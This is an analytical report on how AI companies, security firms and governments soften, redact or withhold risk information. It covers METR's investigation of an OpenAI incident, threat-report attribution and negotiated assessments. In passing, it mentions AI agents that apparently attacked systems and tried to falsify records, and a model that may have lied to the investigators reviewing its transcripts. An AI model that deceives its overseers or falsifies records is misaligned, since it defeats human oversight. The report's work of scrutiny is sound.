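OpenAI chose the dates, supplied the records, redacted the text and commented on its tone. A reader could reasonably object that no investigation on those terms can be independent. The team also relied on an OpenAI model to read the evidence. Three people could not read over a thousand very long transcripts in six days, so they gave most of the work to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. They warned that the model often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and said they couldn't rule out that it had lied to them.

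METR's work depends on good relations with AI companies, and Wijk and colleagues knew that their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again. In a footnote, they made the rare admission that such considerations "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, though they stood by their conclusions. The footnote is first-hand evidence of a motive to soften the report and is close to an admission that they did so, but readers can't tell which sentences were affected.

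In the team's defence, OpenAI voluntarily gave it access, answered its questions openly and shared unredacted chains of thought, which companies guard closely. Wijk and colleagues called the exercise "an excellent precedent", but their praise carries limited weight because they hope to be invited back. A stronger defence is that the report disagrees with OpenAI about why the agents attacked and whether they managed to falsify records.

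METR had accepted similar restrictions at Anthropic, which could have vetoed METR's review of the February risk report but removed nothing from it. OpenAI removed a good deal, though it had also shown the team more sensitive material. Given these restrictions, the outside report is strong evidence of what the agents did between 7 and 13 July, but almost no evidence of how well OpenAI's staff and managers acted.

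### The dismissal of three safety researchers

About five weeks after the reports came out, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, who had been METR's technical contact during the investigation. It also dismissed Mikita Balesni, who had worked on the investigation, and Jasmine Wang, another member of its safety staff.

Both sides agree on little beyond that. OpenAI says the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and they say they did not. In their letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, gave a separate account of each case:

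- Korbak had tried to follow the rules on contact with outsiders, at a time when OpenAI was still writing its policies for an investigation without precedent.
- Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning readable. He removed sensitive details before sharing anything, and understood that senior people supported the work.
- Wang had permission to use an executive's email account for recruiting. She asked the IT department to end her access, but it failed to do so. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she reported it within minutes.

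They also denied leaking information to the press about a new kind of model that would be harder to monitor.

The main dispute is over the reason for the dismissals. Korbak says OpenAI told him in person, but not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. OpenAI publicly replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

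OpenAI told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company gave no specific reasons and did not connect the dismissals to METR or Hugging Face. OpenAI may have evidence that it can't publish without exposing the same sensitive information or breaching its former employees' privacy. Without that evidence, outsiders have three detailed accounts from interested parties and a general denial from another. The researchers' version is easier to check because it is detailed, but nobody has checked it yet.

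Whatever the reason, the dismissals could affect later reports. Wijk and colleagues depended on employees who knew which records existed and what they meant. An employee who isn't sure what counts as misconduct may answer only the questions asked and volunteer nothing else, and a redaction statement wouldn't show that anything was missing.

Korbak and colleagues also fear that OpenAI will use their case to end its work with METR or to give outside auditors much less access. On 12 September, Sam Altman had publicly promised independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's.

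The effect could also be the opposite if the three did mishandle secrets, because a company that enforces its rules may feel safer about letting outsiders in. Either way, employees need to know the rules. The letter asks OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations, which would do the company little harm even if it was right to dismiss all three.

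## Which states, companies and customers threat reports name

Accounts of AI misuse leave many parties unnamed, including OpenAI's "Organization 1". Most of these accounts are threat reports, which security firms and AI companies publish about the hackers, fraudsters and propagandists they have caught. Threat reports describe past events, but scenario writers take their villains from them. If no threat report names a certain government as a culprit, a writer who wants to blame it for a future attack will have little to cite.

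### How investigators arrive at a name

Attribution usually begins when investigators group accounts or attacks that seem related because they share servers, tools or habits. They often give the group a code before they know who is behind it. Anthropic's codes start with GTG, for Generative Threat Group. Palo Alto Networks, an American security company, uses TGR-STA for a temporary group that it believes is aligned with a state.

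Investigators look for signs of where users are located. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes ChatGPT users who drafted emails to American officials in the name of a Hong Kong consultancy. They wrote their prompts in simplified Chinese characters, which are typical of mainland China but not of Hong Kong. They mostly worked mainland business hours and used VPNs, which hide a user's location. OpenAI concluded that the accounts "likely originated in China", but this evidence could not show who employed the users.

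Attributing an operation to a government takes stronger evidence than attributing it to a country, and attackers sometimes supply that evidence themselves. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers misuse of its Claude models since December 2025. It describes Iranian propagandists who used VPNs and foreign phone numbers to reach Claude, then repeatedly told it where they worked. Anthropic checked their roles against public sources.

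Investigators attach a level of confidence to each claim separately. Anthropic stated outright that a group tracking Uyghurs in Syria was aligned with the Chinese government, but it had only "low confidence" that the group was a contractor rather than a state agency. It would be wrong to quote the case as a "low confidence" attribution to China.

The last step is to decide what to publish. Lawyers may worry about a libel suit, and executives about sales or staff abroad. Companies rarely describe this step in public, so a leak from Palo Alto Networks is especially useful.

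### The country Palo Alto Networks left out

On 5 February 2026 Palo Alto Networks' research team, Unit 42, described a spying campaign in which hackers had broken into at least 70 organisations in 37 countries. Its report blamed "a state-aligned group that operates out of Asia". Axios' *Hackers breach 37 countries in ongoing espionage campaign* (2026) noted the same day that the company had not accused any government, although some of the targets resembled those of past Chinese attacks.

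A week later, Reuters cited two people familiar with the matter who said that a draft had connected the hackers to Beijing and that executives had ordered the change (republished in Insurance Journal, 2026). The sources said the executives feared that Beijing would retaliate against Palo Alto's staff in China, where the company lists five offices, or against its clients elsewhere. In January, Reuters had reported that China was banning software from about 15 American and Israeli security companies, including Palo Alto.

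The company first replied, "Attribution is irrelevant." Nicole Hockin, its head of global communications, then said the missing attribution had nothing to do with Chinese procurement rules and called any suggestion otherwise "speculative and false". She said the company had chosen its language to inform and protect governments as well as it could.

The published text partly supports the sources. Unit 42 reported that the hackers worked in a time zone that includes China, that one used the name "JackMa", and that a piece of their malware was originally called "DiaoYu", Chinese for fishing. But when the hackers failed to hide their connection, Unit 42 said only that their internet provider was "in the group's region". It also wrote that a Bolivian presidential candidate had publicly promised to scrap mining deals with "two nations", but it named neither. Someone evidently kept China's name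 out deliberately, though the reason isn't clear from the text.

The two sources' account seems more likely than the company's, but it is not proven, since they did not identify the executives or provide the draft's exact words. One innocent explanation is that Unit 42 was, as it wrote, using a temporary label while it worked out which organisation was responsible. But investigators can know the country before they know the organisation, and the sources said Unit 42's researchers were confident about China. Palo Alto had blamed China for other hacking as recently as September 2025. Tom Hegel of SentinelOne, another security company, told Reuters that the campaign fitted a pattern of operations linked to China.

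Thomas Rid, who studies the history of attribution at Johns Hopkins University, said that a company with local staff has to ask whether it is putting them at risk. Protecting employees is a better reason for silence than protecting sales. The sources described fear for both staff and clients, but readers can't tell which mattered more.

Network defenders lost little from the change, because Unit 42 still published the technical signs of the attack and warned the victims. But anyone who estimates the amount of Chinese hacking by counting published attributions will miss a very large campaign.

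### Who has a name in AI companies' reports

Anthropic and OpenAI name foreign governments more readily than Palo Alto did in this case. The table covers Anthropic's September report and OpenAI's reports from February 2025 to February 2026, including *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) and *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025).

| Party | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| States behind the misuse | Names China, Russia, Iran, the United Arab Emirates and Mali, but no country in five biology cases | Names China, Russia and Iran, often with "likely" or "potentially" |
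| Companies behind the misuse | Names seven Chinese AI companies and firms from France, Turkey and elsewhere | Names a Hong Kong consultancy that suspicious users claimed to work for, but not a banned business customer that ran a scam |
| Hacked or defrauded victims | Mostly unnamed: "an airline", "an energy company" | Individual scam victims unnamed |
| Targets of propaganda or surveillance | Often named, such as Moldova's president and the Presbyterian Church in Taiwan | Japan's prime minister, by office |
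| The company's own customers, as victims | Unnamed | No case found |
| American rivals whose models were also misused | Unnamed | "Another U.S. AI lab" |

Anthropic gave codes to 39 cases in its September report. It traced 16 to China, five to Russia and five to Iran. The other 13 include cases involving criminals, an Iranian opposition group and a weapons team in Yemen. Anthropic did not identify any attacker as American.

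The biology cases have no codes. In one, a service that evaded Anthropic's geographic blocks gave virologists access to Claude, and some of their work was due to take place at a military institute. In another, a researcher planned experiments on adapting bird flu to mammals. Anthropic did not name the countries or institutions because identifying these working scientists might harm them. It did not claim that the scientists intended any harm.

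That is a good reason to leave out a laboratory's name but a weaker reason to leave out its country, unless so few laboratories there do this work that naming the country would identify the laboratory. This may well be true of research on dangerous viruses. Linking a state to possible biological weapons is also a much more serious accusation than linking it to hacking, so Anthropic could have had a diplomatic motive, but there is no evidence of one.

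The missing codes may have been left out because they would have revealed countries that Anthropic wanted to withhold. The codes in the report that start with 1 all belong to groups based in China, those that start with 2 to groups in Russia, and those that start with 3 to groups in Iran, so the first digit seems to stand for a country.

A change in wording can also look like softening when it isn't. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) blamed "a Chinese state-sponsored group". In a September 2026 report, Anthropic described the same operation only as a "suspected state-sponsored campaign". The vaguer phrase is probably just a loose summary, because Anthropic accused Chinese agencies and companies throughout the rest of that report.

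### Victims who can't pay

The best measurement of what threat reports leave out predates those by AI companies. *A tale of two cybers* (Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay, 2020) examined how often security companies' reports covered attacks on civil society, such as activists, journalists and nonprofits. It used 700 public reports on targeted hacking from 2009 to 2018, of which security companies wrote 629 and independent research centres wrote 71.

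Only 82 of the 629 commercial reports (13 percent) discussed such an attack, and 22 (4 percent) made it their main subject. Eight tracked the use of spyware that private firms sell to governments. By 2018, Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, had found infrastructure for such spyware in 51 countries.

Maschmeyer and colleagues argue that security companies' threat reports are largely advertisements. A company impresses buyers by exposing an ingenious attack by a notorious enemy on an important target. The hacking of an activist's phone makes a weaker advertisement, because the activist can't afford the company's services and the attack may have been simple.

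The companies also blamed a narrower set of governments. When they attributed an attack on civil society, they blamed China, Russia or Iran in 35 of 40 cases. The independent centres did so in 6 of 17, and the other governments they blamed included Ethiopia, Mexico, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Most of the security companies are based in North America, and several of the governments they did not name are on good terms with the United States.

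Comparing reports on the same hackers is fairer, because differences between attackers can't explain what the reports leave out. One company found that 36 percent of the targets in a 2016 campaign by APT28, a Russian military intelligence group, belonged to civil society. Only 15 of the 57 commercial reports on APT28 mentioned civil society. In a report on a different group, Trend Micro listed a domain containing "tibetnews" among the technical clues but did not discuss what the domain implied about the group's targets.

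Nobody knows what share of all hacking targets civil society, so 13 percent could in principle be about right. The independent centres specialise in such attacks, and Ronald Deibert, who co-wrote the study, directs Citizen Lab, whose work it uses as a comparison. Security companies mostly see their own customers' networks, so they may never learn about many attacks on activists. Maschmeyer and colleagues accept that their data can't prove the cause, and describe the companies' failure as one of omission.

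AI companies seem less likely than security vendors to overlook victims who can't afford a security firm. Anthropic devoted much of its September report to the surveillance of Uyghurs, Tibetans, Hong Kong democrats and Iranian dissidents. It wasn't trying to sell the victims protection, and it could see these operations because the people running them were using Claude.

### Whether rivals are named and clients are not

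Anthropic's report names competitors, as a cynic might expect, at least when they are Chinese. In February, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of copying Claude through fraudulent accounts. In September, it accused seven: Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek, Zhipu, Xiaomi, SenseTime and MiniMax. It attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone.

Anthropic treated American competitors differently. It found that Zhipu's staff had given up on copying hacking skills from its well-protected Fable model. They switched to an older Claude model and to the best model of "another US AI lab", because they thought both had weaker safeguards. Anthropic admitted the weakness in its own model but did not name the other company, though customers and regulators would have wanted to know. It did name OpenAI when OpenAI helped, for instance by tipping off Anthropic about a propaganda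 campaign in Kenya.

Cooperation may explain this better than rivalry. American AI companies share information about attackers, and a company that publicly embarrassed another might get fewer tips. Anthropic had no such relationship with Alibaba, so it didn't face that risk.

The evidence about customers is mixed. Criminals stole the access keys of several Anthropic customers and used them to attack others at the customers' expense. Anthropic stressed that the criminals had taken the keys from the customers' systems without breaching its own, but it did not name the customers. Withholding the names protects Anthropic's business relationships. But like the partners of Tellmark, the insurer in the invented theft, other firms that deal with those customers don't know whose systems to worry about.

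But Anthropic also left its rivals' customers unnamed. It discovered that Moonshot and DeepSeek had secretly passed some of their users' requests to Claude, and that these requests exposed passwords and internal documents from Chinese companies and a Russian defence agency. Anthropic described the users only in general terms, even though naming them would have hurt its rivals. It seems to withhold the names of most hacking victims, whoever they do business with. Victims may also be less willing to report a theft if they expect publicity.

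Companies may find it harder to name possible investors as threats. *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay on the dangers of powerful AI by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, names the Chinese Communist Party as his greatest worry among those who might use AI to seize or entrench power. It describes other candidates by category: democracies with advanced AI, undemocratic countries that host large data centres, and AI companies, including his own. The wealthy Gulf monarchies fit the second category. In July 2025, WIRED had reported a memo in which Amodei told staff that Anthropic would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar, and that he was not thrilled about it.

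Amodei's essay names a government that was never likely to be a customer, but mentions possible investors only as part of a general class. He was writing about who might abuse AI in future, and that argument is often best made about classes, so the general wording may not be softening, though it looks like it. He was also hard on his own industry, which a purely commercial author would not have been.

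Eight months later, Anthropic attributed a covert campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood to Emirati government officials with "high confidence". The campaign used about 300 fake social media accounts and ghost-written testimony for the UN Human Rights Council. Anthropic could easily have written "a Gulf state" instead of naming the Emirates. This is the clearest case in the report of a company putting candour ahead of a potentially lucrative relationship.

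The simplest explanation for why threat reports name so many Chinese groups is that these groups misuse American models more often than others do. Chinese AI companies have a motive to copy Claude, and they can't buy it openly because Anthropic doesn't sell to China. OpenAI judged that four of the ten cases in its June 2025 report probably came from China, which also fits this explanation.

Both companies' counts also depend on where they look. Anthropic blocks users in China, Russia and Iran, so someone there breaks its rules just by logging in, and signs of such a location can trigger an identity check. An American propagandist with a paid account would attract less attention. A government agency that used Claude lawfully for surveillance under a contract might not count as misuse. To separate these effects from diplomatic caution, a researcher would need to know how many suspicious accounts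 from each country Anthropic investigated and how many it left out of the report.

### Government tests of named and unnamed models

Governments that test AI models also choose which companies to name. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, published an evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company. The evaluation also named the American models used for comparison, which did better on most measures. In its AI Action Plan, the American government had told the center to evaluate Chinese models, so the choice of subject was openly political. A reader who saw only that evaluation would learn far more about the faults of Chinese models than American ones, though the political choice of subject doesn't make the results wrong.

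Britain's AI Security Institute has named the models it tested in some reports and withheld their names in others. In May 2024 it published safety tests of five models identified by colours, so readers couldn't tell whose safeguards had failed. That November it named Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a joint evaluation with its American counterpart. In December 2026 it put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra in the title of a report on their ability to break into a simulated company network.

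The institute relies on companies to let it test models before release, so it has a reason to avoid embarrassing them. Identifying models by colour instead of name can also be enough for a report on the general state of AI safeguards, since readers don't need a ranking. OpenAI had less to fear from being named in December because it had already given both models its highest danger rating for hacking. Customers choosing between the five models tested in 2024 had no such information.

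### Attacker tiers instead of countries

RAND's scale of attackers, from OC1 to OC5, classifies them by resources rather than by name. An OC3 operation has about ten skilled people, several months and up to $1 million. An OC5 operation has about a thousand people, years of preparation and up to $1 billion. RAND devised the scale to help AI companies protect their models from theft, and a company may need the same defences against two governments that are enemies of each other.

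The tiers also stay accurate for longer than a list of countries, since a government can become more capable or change sides. They are therefore a poor example of softening, even though they avoid offending any government. But a company can't use them to work out which of its employees a foreign service might pressure.

AI is making it harder to assign attackers to the tiers. Anthropic found that sophistication "has stopped being a reliable signal" of who is behind an operation. One French-speaking activist, working alone with stolen access to Claude, got into the internal systems of at least 14 organisations. Anthropic says such a campaign would have required many skilled people a year earlier. An investigator who judged the activist by the results might have chosen the tier meant for criminal gangs.

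## How governments negotiate or withhold risk assessments

A security company can accuse a government in a threat report without asking anyone's permission. An assessment that dozens of governments support is harder to write, because the accused may be one of them. Governments can influence such a text at five points:

1. Mandate: they decide what the assessment is for.
2. Scope: they decide which subjects it may cover.
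3. Authors: they nominate or appoint the people who write it.
4. Comments: they ask for changes to drafts.
5. Approval: they accept or reject the final wording.

Early influence is harder to see, because nobody drafts a sentence on a subject that governments have already put out of scope.

The table compares two bodies that assess AI with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for its member governments.

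| | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel on AI | IPCC summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who orders the work? | Governments at a 2023 summit | The UN General Assembly | Member governments |
| Who picks the authors? | The chair | The UN Secretary-General proposes them and the General Assembly appoints them | A bureau of scientists, from names that governments and other organisations put forward |
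| What can governments do to the text? | Their nominees comment on drafts | Give their views at meetings with the co-chairs | Comment on drafts, then approve every line |
| Who decides the final wording? | The chair | The panel's 40 members | Governments, by consensus, with authors present |

### The International AI Safety Report

In November 2023, governments at the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in England, asked for a shared scientific account of advanced AI. Britain commissioned the Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio to lead the work. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the rules for the first edition.

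Bengio appoints the writers and makes the final decisions on scope and wording. Each government that attended the summit nominates one member of an advisory panel, which meets at least twice and comments on drafts. A secretariat collects the comments and coordinates the edits. If the members can't agree, Bengio decides. Anyone who still objects to the near-final text can have the objection printed in a footnote or an appendix.

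Any government's nominee can request a change but cannot require one. A footnote lets readers see both the disputed sentence and the objection to it, whereas a veto would have hidden both.

The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) went first to outside specialists. A consolidated draft then went to the advisory panel, senior researchers, civil society groups and companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. The writers took up suggestions "where appropriate". The report names its reviewers but doesn't list what each one asked for, so an outsider can't tell whether a company or a government had anything removed.

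The report makes no policy recommendations. This rule makes it easier for governments with opposing policies to take part, but it doesn't require the writers to soften a scenario. They could still describe the invented theft of Corvane's model in full and name Vastria as the thief, as long as they did not advise anyone on how to respond.

The 2026 report also dropped bias, environmental damage, privacy and copyright, which the 2025 report had covered, to concentrate on "emerging risks" from the most capable systems. The writers disclosed the omissions in a footnote. Bengio explained that he had consulted widely, that careful analysis is most useful where uncertainty is greatest, and that the UN's new panel would deal with the broader questions. Companies facing copyright lawsuits may have welcomed the change, but there is no evidence that they asked for it.

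In another respect, the second edition became more specific, adding forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute and four scenarios for AI progress to 2030 from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. This suggests that diplomacy does not always make these texts vaguer.

In their section on cyberattacks, Bengio and colleagues write that "one AI developer" reported in November 2025 that "a threat actor" had used its models to automate 80 to 90 percent of the work of an intrusion. The developer was Anthropic, which had publicly blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group. The section does not name any country as an attacker, and China has a nominee on the advisory panel.

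The writers do name some companies. They credit Google with an AI agent that found a serious software flaw, and they name OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind when they describe safeguards against biological weapons. Names also appear with bad news, as in a table in the same section that quotes a report of an attacker who "relied heavily on Claude" to write malware.

The omission of China's name is harder to explain. A diplomatic motive is plausible, but the writers wanted to show what AI can do in an attack, and the attacker's nationality adds little to that. They also could not check Anthropic's attribution themselves. An early draft that named China would be good evidence that the text was softened, but no such draft is public.

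The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report named the US Department of Commerce among other official bodies. The 2026 edition lists panel nominations from 29 countries, including China, Saudi Arabia and Ukraine, but not the United States. Bengio said the American government had commented on earlier versions and then declined to sign the final one. It gave no public reason. It had left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization the month before, so it may have objected more to international agreements in general than to anything in this text.

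The refusal deprived the report of support from the United States, where most of the leading AI companies are based. But the panel only advises, so the United States could not block publication. Nobody outside the process knows whether its earlier comments changed anything.

### The UN panel and military AI

The UN General Assembly created its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. The Assembly's resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), asks the panel's 40 experts for an annual report that is relevant to policy but does not prescribe it. The resolution also excludes military AI from the panel's work, a restriction that grew over successive drafts.

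| Version | What it limits to non-military AI |
|---|---|
| Second revision, June 2025 | Only an earlier UN agreement, the Global Digital Compact |
| Third revision, 24 June | The resolution itself, which "focuses on" non-military AI |
| Fourth revision, 17 July | The resolution and all the panel's activities |
| Final text, 26 August | The same as in July |

In the first of these United Nations drafts, the word "non-military" appears only in the background, so the panel could have argued that it was free to study weapons. The next draft made that argument harder, and the July version made it impossible. The changes show that negotiators tightened the limit deliberately, but the drafts don't record which governments wanted it.

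The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (July 2026), for example, does not discuss military uses of AI or autonomous weapons. The panel decided that this limit also covers chemical and biological misuse wherever the military is involved. Readers can therefore learn that AI is making it easier for terrorists and other private groups to build biological weapons, but not whether it is doing the same for a state's weapons programme. The second scenario is excluded only because of who the actor is, even though the capability and the target may be the same in both.

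The theft from Corvane would be a difficult case. Vastria's intelligence service may not be part of its armed forces, and stealing a model through an insurer's account looks like ordinary espionage, but using the copy to shut two foreign ports looks more like an act of war. The panel might have to describe the theft and leave out the port closures.

There are reasons to exclude military AI besides sparing governments embarrassment. Military information is often classified, and a civilian panel would struggle to check it. The panel explained the exclusion publicly, in a section on its mandate. Governments also discuss military AI in other forums. According to SIPRI, a Swedish institute that studies conflict and arms control, talks on autonomous weapons expanded from Geneva to New York in 2025, and the UN Secretary-General published his first report on military AI. But SIPRI found that many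 of these conversations were still exploratory. Splitting the subject between forums makes it easy to miss risks that involve both civilian and military AI, such as an army's use of a commercial model.

Choosing the experts was contentious too. CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* describes a May 2025 plan for a 20-member committee to appoint them. Governments would have elected half the committee, and the Secretary-General would have chosen the other half. Under the final resolution, the Secretary-General instead recommends all 40 experts after an open call, and the General Assembly appoints them. He must give "due consideration" to governments' nominations, a requirement that was missing from the July draft and returned in August.

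Governments had adopted the resolution without a vote, but in February 2026 the United States objected to the panel as an overreach by the UN and asked for a recorded vote on the appointments. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* records 117 votes in favour, 2 against (the United States and Paraguay) and 2 abstentions. Ukraine, which abstained, complained about Russia's nominee, saying the expert had close ties to Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank.

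Two Americans sit on the panel anyway, as do two Chinese experts and one Russian. They all serve in a personal capacity, and Bengio is one of the two co-chairs. Their report expresses a "broad consensus", and no member has to agree with every point, so 40 people with very different views can put their names to it. But readers can't tell who disagreed with what, as they could from a signed footnote.

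The panel did name countries when it had uncontroversial figures, writing that the United States has 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15 percent. It also warned that concentrating AI in a few companies and countries could lead to "authoritarian capture", but did not identify which ones might be responsible. The same diplomatic caution appears in a map of how well AI serves different languages, which has notes on Kashmir, Sudan's border and the Falkland Islands.

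### The Singapore Consensus

Leaving subjects out matters less when a text is meant to organise research, not to assess danger. In April 2025, researchers met in Singapore to agree on priorities for technical work on AI safety. *Strengthening global AI Safety* describes the outcome as the shared view of more than 100 experts from 11 countries. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, from the Singapore Conference on AI, says the aim was to find research areas "broadly agreed to be valuable".

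The agreed topics are how to assess risks, build trustworthy systems and keep control of them once they are in use. An American and a Chinese laboratory can both want a better test for whether a model is deceiving its users, even if each expects the other's government to misuse AI. Max Tegmark, a physicist who helped organise the meeting, told Euronews (2025) that OpenAI and Anthropic had sent people because safety is in everyone's interest. Xue Lan, a dean at Tsinghua University in Beijing, called the result a promising sign at a time of "geopolitical fragmentation".

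Governments also have a security reason to choose topics carefully. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) points out that the danger of working with a rival depends on the area. Some safety research would also help the rival build stronger models or expose weaknesses in a country's own models, while work on ways to verify an agreement is more likely to benefit both sides.

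The Singapore Consensus is therefore weak evidence of softening, because a list of research topics doesn't need to name a bad actor. It would be a mistake to treat it as a list of the most serious risks, since the participants could hardly turn their own governments' hostility to one another into a joint research project.

### What governments cut from the IPCC's 2014 summary

In 2024 the UK government said that best practice at bodies such as the IPCC had inspired the rules for its AI report. But it did not adopt the IPCC's best-known feature, line-by-line government approval of each summary.

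IPCC authors first write long chapters, which governments and outside experts review. The authors then draft a short summary for policymakers, and government delegations meet for several days to go through it sentence by sentence. One government can hold up a sentence until the others agree to change or delete it. The authors attend to make sure the summary doesn't contradict the chapters, so governments can remove a finding but can't replace it with a false one. Governments accept the chapters as a whole, without negotiating each line.

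In April 2014, the IPCC's working group on limiting climate change met in Berlin to approve its summary. Several developing countries objected to figures in the draft that showed emissions by country income group. The 1992 UN climate treaty had given developed countries heavier duties than the rest, and governments were preparing for the talks that led to the Paris Agreement. A chart showing that middle-income countries' emissions were growing fast would have helped anyone who wanted those countries to do more.

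The delegations could not agree, so the figures by income group were removed from the summary, though they remained in the longer technical summary and the chapters. Those figures showed that upper-middle-income countries accounted for much of the growth in emissions between 2000 and 2010, and that the typical high-income country still emitted about nine times as much per person as the typical low-income one. The cut therefore removed facts that were awkward for both sides in the negotiations.

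Governments cut even more of the passage on international cooperation. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who helped lead the underlying chapter, later wrote that they deleted almost 75 percent of the text. He wrote that the document should perhaps be called a summary *by* policymakers. By his account, the only way to get approval was to remove whatever made any one government uncomfortable.

This is much better evidence than any available about the AI reports. Readers can compare the draft, the approved summary and the underlying chapters, and a senior author described the meeting. The motive was openly diplomatic, and no one claimed that publishing a chart of emissions would help an attacker.

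Scholars who worked on the 2014 report disagree about what went wrong. In *Getting serious about categorizing countries* (2014), David Victor, Reyer Gerlagh and Giovanni Baiocchi regretted the loss of the figures and wanted social scientists to develop better-grounded ways of grouping countries. In *Political implications of data presentation* (2014), Navroz Dubash, Marc Fleurbaey and Sivan Kartha argued that the way authors arrange data can favour one side of a negotiation, and that governments had reason to care about it. Sorting countries by present income, for example, draws attention away from their past emissions.

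Ottmar Edenhofer, who co-chaired the working group, and his colleague Jan Minx defended the process in *Mapmakers and navigators, facts and values* (2014). They compared scientists to mapmakers who lay out the possible routes, and governments to navigators who choose among them. This describes the chapters well but the summary less well, because governments in Berlin also removed some of the scientists' material from the summary.

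The Berlin meeting was unusual, however. In *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* (2016), Katharine Mach and colleagues compared successive versions of IPCC summaries and found that government review and approval generally made them longer, and that outright failures to agree were rare. Judging the whole process by the 2014 figures would overestimate how much governments usually delete.

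A similar dispute could arise over AI. A table of cyberattacks by country of origin would be as unwelcome to some governments as a chart of emissions by income group. Scholars could make the same objection to it, because the counts depend on whom investigators watch.

### Assessments that single governments held back

A government that writes its own assessment has no foreign delegations to satisfy, but it can still decide not to publish it. Three recent cases illustrate this, though only the first is mainly about AI.

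In October 2024, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) helped run a red-teaming exercise at a computer security conference in Virginia, where teams of researchers tried to make several AI systems, including Meta's Llama, misbehave. According to WIRED, which described the unpublished report on the exercise in August 2025, the teams found 139 new ways to make the systems misbehave, including getting them to leak personal information. They also found that some categories in NIST's own guide to AI risks were too vague to be useful in practice.

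NIST finished an AI report near the end of Joe Biden's presidency but never released it. People familiar with the matter told WIRED that it was one of several AI documents the agency withheld for fear of clashing with the incoming Trump administration. One source said publishing had already become very difficult under Biden, which makes a purely partisan explanation less convincing. NIST did not comment.

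If the sources are right, NIST withheld the findings because it feared the incoming administration's reaction. That motive was political, and it resembled a diplomatic one except that no foreign government was involved. There is no sign that the companies whose systems failed the test asked NIST to withhold the findings, although they benefited. The decision mainly hurt other testers, who could have learned which parts of NIST's guide didn't work.

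From 1997 to 2021 the National Intelligence Council, which brings together the views of American intelligence agencies, published a long-range forecast called *Global Trends* every four or five years. The last, *Global Trends 2040* (2021), described five scenarios for the world, including one in which the United States and China compete but keep trading. The forecasts were public and named the country's rivals, so they are a useful example of official candour.

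In August 2025 the office of Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, announced that it was closing the group that wrote them. It said that a draft of the next edition had broken professional standards and promoted a political agenda contrary to the president's priorities. The first charge would be a methodological reason to stop publication, and the second a political one. Without the draft, outsiders can't judge either charge or see how American analysts would have revised their 2021 scenarios after four years of rapid progress in AI.

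In January 2026 the British government published a security assessment of what would happen if major ecosystems such as the Amazon rainforest collapsed. Press reports said the prime minister's office had stopped its release the previous autumn. The government released it after Green Alliance, a campaign group, made a freedom of information request. The Times reported that the published text was abridged and that a longer version went further on migration and conflict abroad.

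The public version still warned that every critical ecosystem is on a path to collapse, and that some could begin to collapse from 2030. If officials wanted to avoid frightening people, they didn't cut very much. They may have removed judgements about other countries for security reasons, since the assessment drew on intelligence work. But a forecast of war between two named states could also offend both, so the security and diplomatic reasons are hard to separate. Britain had also withheld the findings of an earlier pandemic exercise.

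In all three cases, the public learned about the missing material from journalists, campaigners or an official announcement. None of the governments published a list of what it had removed, whereas Anthropic marked each redaction in its first risk report.

### What governments gain by negotiating

The best defence of negotiated texts is that governments find it harder to reject a finding, or dismiss it as foreign propaganda, once they have negotiated its wording and accepted it. A vaguer statement backed by 100 governments may therefore lead to more action than a precise one from a think tank. Members of the *International AI Safety Report*'s advisory panel are expected to promote its findings in their own countries, according to the UK government notice that lists them.

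The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) proposed letting governments revise the wording of the UN AI panel's reports by a two-thirds majority, to increase their political commitment. This would prevent a single country from blocking a sentence, which is possible under the IPCC's consensus rule. But a two-thirds majority could still remove a finding that embarrassed its members, and might do so more easily than under consensus, where any one government can resist a change.

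The General Assembly did not give itself power over the panel's text. Its members can comment on the panel's work at meetings, but the panel decides what to write. The AI Safety Report's chair has similar freedom. This protects both reports from the kind of cuts governments made in Berlin, but it also leaves governments less committed to them. The United States, for example, could withdraw from the AI report without disputing any of its text.

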